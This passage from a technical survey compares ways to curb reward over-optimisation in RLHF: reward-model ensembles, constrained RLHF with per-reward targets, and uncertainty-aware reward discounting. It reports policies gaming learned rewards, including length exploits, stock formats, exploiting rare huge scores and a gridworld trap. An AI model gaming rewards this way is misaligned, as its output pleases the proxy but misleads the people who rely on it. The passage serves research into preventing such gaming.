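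Coste and colleagues used a gold-model set-up like Gao and colleagues' and made a quarter of the preference labels wrong. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation during reinforcement learning, and adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered. This is good evidence that ensembles do more than a drift penalty alone, at least for errors that differ between members.

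However, their ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model, which makes shared errors more likely. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar text. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Ensembles with separately pretrained members also gave better results than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

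Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate gaming. Summaries were too short when models were trained for factuality and too long when they were trained for quality, and assistants overused stock formats. The ensemble members had all learned from the same preference data and shared its biases. Pretraining several models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as averaging the members' weights or giving one network several scoring heads, but these do little to remove a bias found throughout the training data.

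### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a target for each reward and trained the model to reach it without going further. They used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Raising either reward past a certain value, which they called its proxy point, lowered the evaluation score. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward separately.

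Their most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to its starting policy while each average reward J equals its target θ. Training maximises

−KL + w₁(J₁ − θ₁) + w₂(J₂ − θ₂)

and adjusts the weights as it goes. While a reward is below its target, its weight rises. When the reward overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, so that the model loses by scoring higher. This avoids a weakness of fixed weights, which a designer usually tunes for one length of training. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the constrained version was more stable than ordinary training.

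The version closest to a simple cap, which maximised the rewards subject to an upper limit on each, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low also led to worse results.

The designer needs some access to the true reward to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs and a mix of automatic measures of text quality and diversity. A variant that searched for targets during a single run still needed those measures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the constrained method to a learned reward model and located the proxy point with a gold model. Outside such experiments, people would have to provide these evaluations, and a designer who has them could also use them to decide when to stop ordinary training.

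The constraints also apply to average rewards, and Kwa and colleagues showed that this kind of limit is unsafe when errors are heavy-tailed. If a reward model occasionally gives enormous scores, a policy can reach a target with the least change from its starting point by producing a few answers that get those scores and leaving the rest unchanged. Combining the constraints with a limit on each answer's score would avoid this.

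### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's value when estimates of it disagree. The learner has five value estimates for each action and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings in the main experiments, it picks the action with the highest

average value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

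where σ_m is the standard deviation of the value estimates and σ_h is that of the annotators' ratings. An action worth 4 with σ_m = σ_h = 1 counts as 1.33, less than an action worth 2 on which everyone agrees.

In a six-by-six grid, a trap gave a proxy reward of 4 on every visit and the intended goal gave 10. By the end of training, an ordinary learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the learner with discounting hardly visited it. When only the value estimates determined the discount, the learner averaged four visits.

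The simulated annotators made the task easier than it would be in practice. One of them gave much noisier ratings at the trap than elsewhere, so disagreement marked the place the learner was supposed to avoid. Real raters may hardly disagree about a persuasive but wrong answer.

Discounting also didn't clearly lead to the intended behaviour. The true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, but a learner would get −4.0 by wandering for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaching the goal. The proxy return of 9.1 would fit a short route to the goal, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the proxy and true returns, although those averages differ by 13.1.

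The formula can also misrank actions when values are negative. An action with an average value of −4 and a total uncertainty of 3 counts as −1, so it ranks above an action with a value of −2 and no uncertainty. The discount draws the learner towards actions that are both harmful and uncertain. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty, as in the ensemble rule that penalises variance, avoids this error.
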